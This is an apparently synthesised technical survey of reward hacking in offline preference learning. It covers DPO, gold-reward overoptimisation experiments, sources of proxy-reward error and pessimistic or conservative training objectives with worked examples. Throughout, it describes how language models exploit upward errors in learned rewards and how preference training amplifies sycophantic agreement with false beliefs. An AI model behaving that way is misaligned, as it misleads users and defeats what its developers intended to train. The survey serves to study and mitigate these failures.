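# Pessimistic and conservative objectives against reward hacking in offline preference learning

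## How a model trained on fixed preferences comes to exploit its reward

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, and many also train it on preferences, which are judgements by people or another model about which of two responses to a prompt is better. A preference dataset is a fixed collection of these judgements, and each entry holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The training procedure uses these entries to infer a reward, a number that stands for the quality of a response, and shifts the model towards responses with high rewards.

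The reward inferred from preferences is an estimate, and in places it is wrong. Reward hacking, also called overoptimisation, occurs when training on this estimate lowers true quality, or leaves it poor, while the estimate keeps rising. A fixed dataset makes the problem harder to catch because no one judges the new responses that the model produces as it changes. Pessimistic and conservative objectives are one family of remedies. They change the quantity that training maximises so that a response gets less credit, or none, when the dataset contains little evidence about it.

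### From comparisons to a reward

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $r^*(x,y)$ for the true reward, the quality that developers want to measure and cannot observe directly. Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

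Two responses with equal reward each win half of the comparisons between them. The better response wins about 73% of comparisons when the reward gap is 1 and about 95% when it is 3. Some labels will therefore be wrong even when the raters' tastes match the true reward exactly. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the win probabilities.

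Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual route from labels to a trained model. Developers first fit a reward model, typically the language model itself with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The fit minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The fitted $\hat r$ is the proxy reward. A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the loss; a gap of 1 in the right direction adds 0.31, and the same gap in the wrong direction 1.31. The average runs over the responses in the dataset and over no others. For any other text, $\hat r$ takes whatever value the network's generalisation happens to produce.

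The next step trains the policy $\pi$, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each response a probability. The objective is expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, from which preference training starts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty should keep the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate, and should also preserve variety. Researchers disagree about how well it keeps the policy near those responses.

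### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. The exponential explains much of reward hacking because it amplifies errors in the estimated reward as much as real differences. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

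Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

They then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears on both sides of the difference and cancels. What remains is a probability for each label in terms of the policy alone, and fitting the policy to the labels by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

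$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected response, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. The proxy reward is now the scaled log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which can be as wrong as any separate reward model.

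The loss in DPO and related methods constrains only the relative probability of the two responses in each pair. Both can lose probability while the loss improves, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute these methods' overoptimisation to this lack of constraint. In their analysis, the loss acts like a KL penalty only while the policy stays close to the model that produced the data.

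### Two meanings of "offline"

Researchers use "offline" for two arrangements that fail in different ways. In one, the preference labels are fixed, but the policy keeps generating new responses, which a learned reward model scores. In the other, as in standard DPO, the policy trains only on the stored pairs and generates no responses during training. Nguyen and colleagues call a method online if it samples responses from the current policy, so they count ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model as online, even though it collects no new human labels. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, define offline preference optimisation by what it starts from, an initial model and a fixed preference dataset.

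When a method samples fresh responses, the reward model assigns an explicit score to text unlike anything in its training data. Any error appears in that score, which the method can adjust. Without sampling, there is no such score, so any caution must be built into the loss on the stored pairs. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both kinds of training overoptimised, but training without sampling lost more quality as the policy moved away from the reference model.

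Preference training without sampling is still used, but rarely on its own. The most recent example is *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on open models from a Swiss public consortium. The 70-billion-parameter model went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, then DPO on 245,898 stored pairs, and finally an online variant of DPO in which a judge model scores fresh responses. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained without the stored pairs. The team had wanted to leave them out for the larger model too, but online DPO alone made its responses short and brittle. The offline and online stages together raised the 70B model's average on the team's development benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.2%.

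*Olmo 3* (2025), which covers another fully open model family, puts DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and finds that reinforcement learning improves the model more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. For the 32B reasoning model, DPO itself raised the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7 but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 83.9 to 80.6. Reinforcement learning then raised the IFEval score to 89.0. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also ends its post-training with DPO, reusing the Olmo 3 instruction model's preference data unchanged on a different architecture. In contrast, *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than the offline version, and its developers adopted the online one.

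These recipes also bring out the difference between the reference model, where training starts, and the data distribution, from which the dataset's responses came. The original DPO derivation could mostly ignore this difference. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the two coincide, because in their pipeline the reference model writes the responses that raters compare. When the model behind a public dataset is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, which narrows the mismatch.

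In current practice, the mismatch is often large. The stored responses for Apertus 1.5 came from 24 models with between 0.5 and 675 billion parameters, while the reference model was Apertus's own checkpoint after reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that in roughly half of the preference data for the 7B Olmo 3 instruction model, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two shifts, one between the trained policy and the data and one between the initial model and the data. Because of the second shift, a policy can stay close to its reference model and still produce responses that the dataset barely covers.

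### The gold-reward experiment

Observing a fall in the true reward requires measuring it, and human ratings are too expensive to collect at every training step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, an approach later studies have widely copied. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them, and held out the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

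They optimised in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and the procedure keeps the one with the highest proxy score; in reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. In both cases the proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves fitted

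$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with coefficients $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, so at twice the best distance all the gain has gone. The authors chose this form on data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still held. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than chance.

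The experiment is now four years old and used models of the GPT-3 generation, so its coefficients are a poor guide to current systems. Its analysis of why the gold score falls is still useful. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises by only a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy score. That fraction is half if the gold reward and the noise have equal variance. Under the well-behaved noise that Gao and colleagues assume, the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did, so this noise can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy rewards length without limit, even when more text no longer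 helps.

The labelling method supports them. The gold model always marked its higher-scoring response as preferred, so the dataset contained none of the chance reversals that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for human raters, yet the decline still happened.

### Three sources of error in the reward

Chance is the simplest source of error. If two responses differ in true reward by 1 and the dataset compares them only once, the label favors the worse response about 27% of the time. Five independent labels on the same pair reduce the chance of a wrong majority to about 12%, and more labels bring it closer to zero. Rashidinejad and Tian base their account of reward hacking on this kind of error. They show that DPO and several of its variants can learn a poor policy because of a single unlucky label on a rarely sampled response, even when the dataset covers the best response well.

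Extrapolation is different because the relevant labels do not exist. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured its effect in a gold-reward set-up. They collected the responses that a policy produced during reinforcement learning and classed a response as supported if every token in it had non-zero estimated probability under the distribution of the preference data. They then paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether proxy and gold reward agreed on which was better. The two rewards agreed 75.91% of the time on supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, but 58.10% of the time on unsupported ones, where chance would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued.

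A proxy that is nearly guessing will underrate about as often as it overrates, so poor accuracy does not by itself mean overestimation. The bias comes from optimisation, which searches for high scores and so finds and reinforces the upward errors.

The remaining source is a bias that runs through the whole dataset. If raters as a group like something that the developers do not want, a perfectly fitted reward model will reward it, and more labels will only make the estimate of that preference more precise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for agreement with a user's false belief. When the learned reward is on average higher for responses that agree than for responses that correct the user, even weak optimisation makes agreement more common than in the starting model. Gao and colleagues had named the general problem, a mismatch between labels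 and what people intend, as the main thing their set-up could not capture, because their gold model defines the true reward and so cannot be biased.

In a case from a real pipeline, Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, pushed back on each answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. For the 7B Olmo 3 model, the rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Yet the preference data contained no overt example of the behaviour, and filtering out up to 60,000 suspect pairs made little difference. Training only on the half of the data written by the two Qwen models gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels in that half reduced it to 0.6%. This is not a pure case of exploiting fixed preferences, because only 4% of the dataset is multi-turn conversations, so the model must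 also have generalised to a situation it had rarely met. But the tendency it generalised was spread across a very large number of innocuous pairs.

Whether pessimism can help depends on which of these errors is occurring. A pessimistic method scores a policy by a low but still plausible estimate of its reward, and this estimate drops furthest where data are scarce. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 2.0, give or take 1.5, and another has 1.0, give or take 0.1. The plain estimates rank the first higher, but the low estimates, 0.5 and 0.9, rank the second higher. The second is the safer choice if the 2.0 came from one or two lucky labels. The same reasoning applies in principle to extrapolation, which is the extreme case where labels are missing altogether. But a reward model returns a single number for any text, with no margin of error, so a method needs some other way to detect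 when a response is unlike the training data.

Pessimism does not correct a bias that the labels share. If a flattering answer scores 2.0 and an honest one 1.5, each give or take 0.1 because the dataset holds thousands of similar comparisons, the low estimates are 1.9 and 1.4, and the flattering answer still scores higher. Every reward function that fits the labels well has the same bias, so choosing the most cautious one does not remove it. Keeping the policy near its starting point may limit how far the bias is amplified, but it also limits real improvements. The correction has to come from outside the labels. Shapira and colleagues derive one, a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level, but it requires someone to have already identified agreement as the thing to penalise.

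## Why a lower estimate of reward protects where data are missing

Lowering an estimated reward where data are scarce keeps optimisation from exploiting its upward errors, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)]$ be the average true reward of a policy. Choose any good policy $\pi$ as the comparator, the standard that training should match, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the estimate $\hat r$. Adding and subtracting the estimated reward of each policy gives

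$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*-\hat r]}_{\text{error on the comparator}}-\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]\big)}_{\text{gain in estimated reward}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]}_{\text{error on the chosen policy}}.$$

The gain in estimated reward is never negative, because $\hat\pi$ maximises the estimate, so only the two errors can add to the loss. The comparator does not depend on the dataset, so the error on it is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as data about its responses accumulate. The error on the chosen policy is harder to control, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out, because the estimate and the policy both come from the same data, and maximisation selects the policy partly for the errors in its estimated reward.

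A small example shows how strong this selection is. Suppose that ratings are either 0 or 1, and that one response has a true mean of 0.7 and 400 ratings, while ten others each have a true mean of 0.5 and two ratings. Each of the ten has a one in four chance of receiving two 1s, so the chance that at least one has a perfect average is $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. When that happens, a worse response has the highest average, although none of the eleven estimates is biased. More ratings of the good response would not help. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* and show that it arises even in choices this simple.

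Now replace $\hat r$ with a lower bound $\underline r$, an estimate that never exceeds the true reward, and let $\hat\pi$ maximise that instead. The error on the chosen policy becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\underline r-r^*]$, which cannot be positive. What remains is

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*-\underline r]\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Gamma].$$

The last step assumes that $\underline r=\hat r-\Gamma$, where the margin $\Gamma(x,y)$ is at least as large as the error of $\hat r$ in either direction. Both remaining averages are over the comparator's responses only, so even large errors on other responses do not weaken the guarantee, provided that $\underline r$ underestimates the reward there.

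The result also holds with the KL penalty used in preference training. Xiong and colleagues show that, for the penalised objective with weight $\beta$, the gain in estimated reward becomes $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, which is also never negative. But the penalty does not remove the error on the chosen policy from the equation, so a valid lower bound is still needed to do that.

### Three responses and their margins

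Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, take as their starting point, supplies a margin for averages. For $n$ independent ratings between 0 and 1, the observed mean lies within

$$\Gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. Setting $\delta=0.05$ gives 95% margins for three possible responses to one prompt:

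| Response | Ratings | Mean | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| B | 100 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| C | 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.01 |

C has the highest mean, but A has the highest lower bound, so a pessimistic rule picks A. The data don't show that C is worse than A, because C's two ratings are compatible with almost any true mean. A's true mean, however, is very probably above 0.63.

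Each margin holds with 95% probability separately, but the argument works only if they all hold together. For three responses, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/3$ is enough, and it widens A's margin only to 0.08. Even with a million responses, A's margin would be 0.15, because it depends on the number of responses only through a logarithm. The greater difficulty for language models is that almost no response has its own ratings, so any useful margin has to draw on the ratings of similar responses.

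### When one action leads to another

In a simulated control task, each action changes the situation, or state, in which the next action takes place. Jin and colleagues extend the argument to such tasks with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step and works backwards. At step $h$ it gives action $a$ in state $s$ the value

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a\big]-\Gamma_h(s,a),\qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max_a \hat Q_h(s,a),$$

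where $s'$ is the next state and $\Gamma_h$ bounds the error in the estimated reward and future value combined. Because the subtraction happens at every step, caution spreads backwards. An action with plenty of data still loses value if it leads to a state with little. Each step underestimates by at most twice its margin, so the loss against the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most $2\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)]$, the sum of the doubled margins along the path that the best policy takes.

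Algorithms that can gather new data often add a similar margin as a bonus so that they try uncertain actions. Jin and colleagues subtract the margin instead. They prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do better from the same dataset, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

Tighter margins also help, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a version of pessimistic value iteration whose margins scale with the variance of the outcome. Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes the largest possible variance, which for ratings between 0 and 1 means a standard deviation of 0.5. If the ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 0.1, the main part of a variance-based margin is a fifth as wide as the Hoeffding margin.

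### Coverage of one policy or of every policy

The guarantee depends on the margins along the comparator's responses, and those depend on how often the dataset contains such responses. With $\mu$ for the data distribution, a common measure of this is the coverage coefficient

$$C(\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

Single-policy coverage requires $C(\pi)$ to be finite for one good policy, while all-policy coverage requires $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C(\pi)$ to be finite, where $\Pi$ contains every policy that training might select. In the three-response example, the dataset holds 502 ratings, so a policy that always writes A has a coefficient of $502/400$, or about 1.26. The coefficient is 5.02 for a policy that always writes B and 251 for one that always writes C. The all-policy coefficient is therefore 251, although one good policy has a coefficient close to the minimum of 1.

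The two conditions give very different guarantees. Pessimism limits the loss against A to twice A's margin, about 0.14. Maximising the plain mean may select any of the three responses, so the limit on its loss is A's margin plus the widest of the three margins. That sum is 1.03, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Xiong and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning from preferences and DPO both need all-policy coverage to reach the best policy, and a prompt has too many possible responses for that coverage to be attainable.

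Single-policy coverage also explains a link between pessimism and imitation learning. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses an algorithm that maximises a lower confidence bound. Its loss falls in proportion to $1/N$ when nearly all of the $N$ samples come from an expert, and in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ in the usual case. The same algorithm can therefore handle both expert and mixed datasets, while copying the expert suits only the first.

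No algorithm can guarantee good performance unless the data give some coverage of a good policy. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves this with three actions and a dataset that records only the first, always with reward 0. In one possible world, the second action has reward 1 and the third has reward 0; in another, these rewards are swapped. The dataset is identical in both worlds. Any algorithm must choose at least one of the two untried actions with probability at most one half, and in the world where that action has reward 1, the algorithm loses at least half of the available reward. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, concludes more generally that an infinite coefficient rules out consistent improvement unless further assumptions hold.

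Density ratios can become very large for long responses. Even if a policy gives each token at most 1.1 times its probability under the data distribution, the ratio for a 100-token response can reach $1.1^{100}$, about 13,800. This is less of a problem if we assume that the reward model scores responses by shared features, because data on one response then carry information about another. The right coefficient in that case measures how well the dataset covers those features.

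### Preference labels need a baseline

The example with A, B and C used absolute ratings, but a preference dataset contains none. Its labels constrain only differences in reward, which is a problem for any method that ranks policies by their worst plausible reward.

Suppose two candidate rewards fit the labels equally well. Both give response D a reward of 0.5, but the first gives response E 0.4 and the second gives it 1.0. The worst case is 0.5 for D and 0.4 for E, so D wins. Adding 1 to both of the first candidate's rewards, which makes them 1.5 for D and 1.4 for E, doesn't change how well it fits the labels. But the worst case is now 0.5 for D and 1.0 for E, so E wins because of an arbitrary constant.

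Subtracting the reward of a fixed baseline policy $\pi_b$ solves the problem:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r]\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards that are plausible given the data. With D as the baseline, D scores 0 under both candidate rewards and E scores −0.1 or 0.5, so D has the better worst case. With E as the baseline, E scores 0 and D scores 0.1 or −0.5, so E has the better worst case. Adding a constant to either reward doesn't change these scores.

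The choice of baseline matters because the policy stays there when the evidence is too weak to justify moving away. The baseline always scores 0, so the selected policy scores at least 0, and if $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, the selected policy is no worse than the baseline under that reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend using the distribution that produced one side of the recorded pairs, so that the selected policy performs at least as well as that distribution. Xiong and colleagues mention the initial model as a typical choice.

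### A case in which the plain estimate fails

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that pessimism can succeed on preference data where the standard fit fails. The proof assumes a linear reward $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists known features of a response and $\theta$ their unknown weights. In a language model, $\phi$ would usually be the output of the network's second-to-last layer.

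Their example has four responses. For illustration, let the feature that lowers the reward be a fabricated citation, with a weight of −1, and the feature that raises it be a worked example, with a weight of 0.1.

| Response | Fabricated citation | Worked example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 |
| 3 | no | no | 0.0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

Of the $n$ comparisons in the dataset, $n-1$ compare response 1 with response 2, and one compares response 2 with response 3. Response 4, the best, never appears. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the response with the fabricated citation wins the single comparison about 27% of the time. When it does, and the many comparisons of responses 1 and 2 turn out as they normally would, the maximum-likelihood fit gives fabricated citations a positive weight. The policy then writes response 1 or 2, whose reward is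 at least 1 below that of the best response. Zhu and colleagues prove an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this, because the responses in the extra pairs do not differ in whether they contain a fabricated citation.

The pessimistic version scores a policy by

$$\hat\theta^\top(\phi_\pi-v)\;-\;f_n\,\sqrt{(\phi_\pi-v)^\top(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

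Here $\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector and $v$ is the baseline's. The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is the average outer product of the feature differences in the recorded pairs, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite, and $f_n$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The square root is large when the policy differs from the baseline in a direction in which the recorded pairs seldom differ. In the example, with response 3 as the baseline, the square root for the fabricated citation grows as $\sqrt n$ while $f_n$ shrinks, so the penalty on responses 1 and 2 does not shrink as $n$ grows. Response 4 differs from the baseline only by the worked example, just as response 1 differs from response 2. That difference appears in $n-1$ recorded comparisons, so the penalty on response 4 vanishes as $n$ grows and the loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

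A response that no one has compared can still be covered if the data cover the relevant feature difference. The choice of the baseline $v$ matters for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them provides information about the second feature only, so the uncertainty of the first response taken alone can be arbitrarily large. If $v$ is the feature vector of the second response, the shared feature cancels and the uncertainty is at most 1.

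The general bound for $d$ features is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the feature coverage of the best policy, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes linear rewards. For nonlinear rewards, the bound has a remainder that does not disappear as $n$ grows, and the algorithm may not carry over directly to a neural network.

Xiong and colleagues compare two ways to apply the penalty. Computing one margin for the policy's average features gives a smaller penalty because opposite deviations cancel. It also keeps the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline on the KL-penalised objective. Computing a margin for each response gives a looser bound but produces an ordinary reward that a standard training algorithm can use unchanged.

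### Rewards that need not be linear

Zhan and colleagues drop the linear form and allow any class of reward functions. Their algorithm finds the reward that makes the labels most probable, then keeps every reward whose log-likelihood is within a tolerance $\zeta$ of the maximum. These rewards form the set $\mathcal R$ in the max-min objective above.

The set narrows as a pair is compared more often. If one response wins 8 of 10 comparisons, the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. With $\zeta=2$, the set includes gaps from −0.02 to 3.33, so in the worst case the winner has no advantage. If the response wins 80 of 100, the best fit is the same, but the smallest gap in the set is 0.91.

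Coverage becomes a comparison of errors. Rashidinejad and Tian write Zhan and colleagues' coefficient for prompts and responses. With $\Delta_r=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$ for the difference that a candidate reward assigns and $\Delta_*$ for the true one, it is

$$C_\mu(\pi,\pi_b)=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_b}[\Delta_*-\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}[(\Delta_*-\Delta_r)^2]}}\right\}.$$

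The coefficient is the amount by which a candidate reward function undervalues the comparator relative to the baseline, divided by the candidate's typical error on recorded pairs. It is large if some candidate fits the recorded pairs well but still badly undervalues the comparator. It is zero when the comparator is the baseline.

The guarantee then takes the form

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;c\;C_\mu(\pi,\pi_b)\;\kappa\;\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}},$$

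where $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class and $1/\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. The factor $\kappa$ reflects a weakness of preference labels. When one response is far better, it wins almost every comparison, and the labels hardly distinguish a large gap from a very large one. For differences of up to 1, $\kappa$ is about 5; for differences of up to 5 it is about 150. Because the required number of comparisons grows with $\kappa^2$, the wider range needs nearly 900 times as many for the same guarantee. The formula describes how the loss depends on coverage and sample size better than it predicts the loss of any real model.

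Zhan and colleagues also prove that it is not enough for the dataset to cover each step of a good policy, which is a weaker condition than covering whole sequences. A label on a whole sequence does not identify which step was responsible for it, so the value of the right combination can remain unknown even when every step appears often. This holds even if the true reward is a sum over steps. Raters usually judge complete responses, so a dataset in which each token appears often does not by itself protect a language model.

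Finding the policy that performs best under the worst-case reward is computationally hard in general, so practical methods approximate it. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses adversarial training.

### What the protection assumes and what it costs

Both sets of proofs assume that the true reward belongs to the model class. If it does not, the true reward can fall outside even a narrow margin. In the four-response example, the dataset shows the value of a worked example only in answers with a fabricated citation. Suppose raters like worked examples only in such answers. The linear model cannot express this, so it applies the same value to response 4 and subtracts only a small penalty, and its lower bound can be above the true reward. Labels that share a bias, such as a taste for flattery, can also make the lower bound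 too high.

The margins also have to match the amount of independent evidence. If A's 400 ratings were 20 independent judgements, each copied 20 times, the correct margin would be 0.30 and the lower bound 0.40, below B's 0.46. A method that counted the copies as independent would make A's margin too small and choose A instead of B.

Even with valid margins, pessimism passes over good responses that have few ratings. C's true mean may be 0.95, in which case choosing A forgoes a quarter of the rating scale. C would need 19 ratings at that average to overtake A, but C has only two, and an offline method cannot collect more. The guarantee still holds because C's margin is so wide that the bound on the loss relative to C is almost meaningless.

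Too much caution can also make the method choose a worse response because it has more data. Suppose we add a response with a mean of 0.55 from 10,000 ratings, whose lower bound is 0.54. A still ranks first with 0.63. If we triple every margin, A's bound falls to 0.50 but the new response's falls only to 0.51, so the method chooses the new response.

### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

A cautious method could instead minimise regret, the shortfall from the best policy under whichever reward is true. The two aims can lead to different choices. Take responses D and E again, with their original rewards:

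| | D | E |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward under one candidate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reward under the other | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Worst-case return | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Maximising the worst-case return selects D, but minimising the worst-case regret selects E, because E can fall short of the best response by at most 0.1 and D by as much as 0.5. The two criteria still disagree when the policy can randomise. The policy with the largest worst-case return always writes D, while the one with the smallest worst-case regret writes E five times out of six.

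Regret has the technical advantage that constants in the reward cancel without a baseline, because it compares two policies under the same reward. But it penalises missed opportunities, and the largest potential ones are responses without data. For example, if a well-recorded response has a true reward between 0.40 and 0.45 and an unrecorded one could have any reward from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret is 0.60 for choosing the recorded response and 0.45 for choosing the unrecorded one. If the policy must choose a single response, minimising worst-case regret therefore selects the unrecorded one.

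## Excluding responses that the preference data do not support

The most direct way to stop training from choosing responses that the data do not support is to exclude them. This requires a test for whether the dataset supports a response, but no margin of error. Researchers developed the idea on simulated control tasks, where its main drawback was already apparent, before applying it to language models.

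### Two methods from control tasks

An algorithm that learns control from a fixed log estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward to expect after taking that action in a given state. The estimate combines the recorded reward with the estimated value of the policy's next action. If the log has no example of that next action, its value is a guess that becomes part of the target for the step before. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting error "extrapolation error" and introduces batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) to reduce it. In BCQ, a generative model proposes actions that resemble the recorded ones, and the policy picks only from those proposals.

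*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) leaves the choice of actions open and lowers their values, so that the policy trains against a lower bound on its own performance. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the loss that pushes down the values of actions the policy favours and pushes up the values of recorded ones. For an action $a$ that the data distribution $\mu$ contains in state $s$, each update subtracts

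$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

from the ordinary value, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the bracket is the chi-squared divergence between policy and data.

This penalty depends on how often the policy takes an action relative to how often that action appears in the data. *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows why that can go wrong. Suppose 90% of the log for some state records a bad action and 10% a good one, and the policy has learned to take the good one 90% of the time. With $\alpha=1$, CQL lowers the value of the good action by 8 and raises the value of the bad one by 0.89, although the log contains both.

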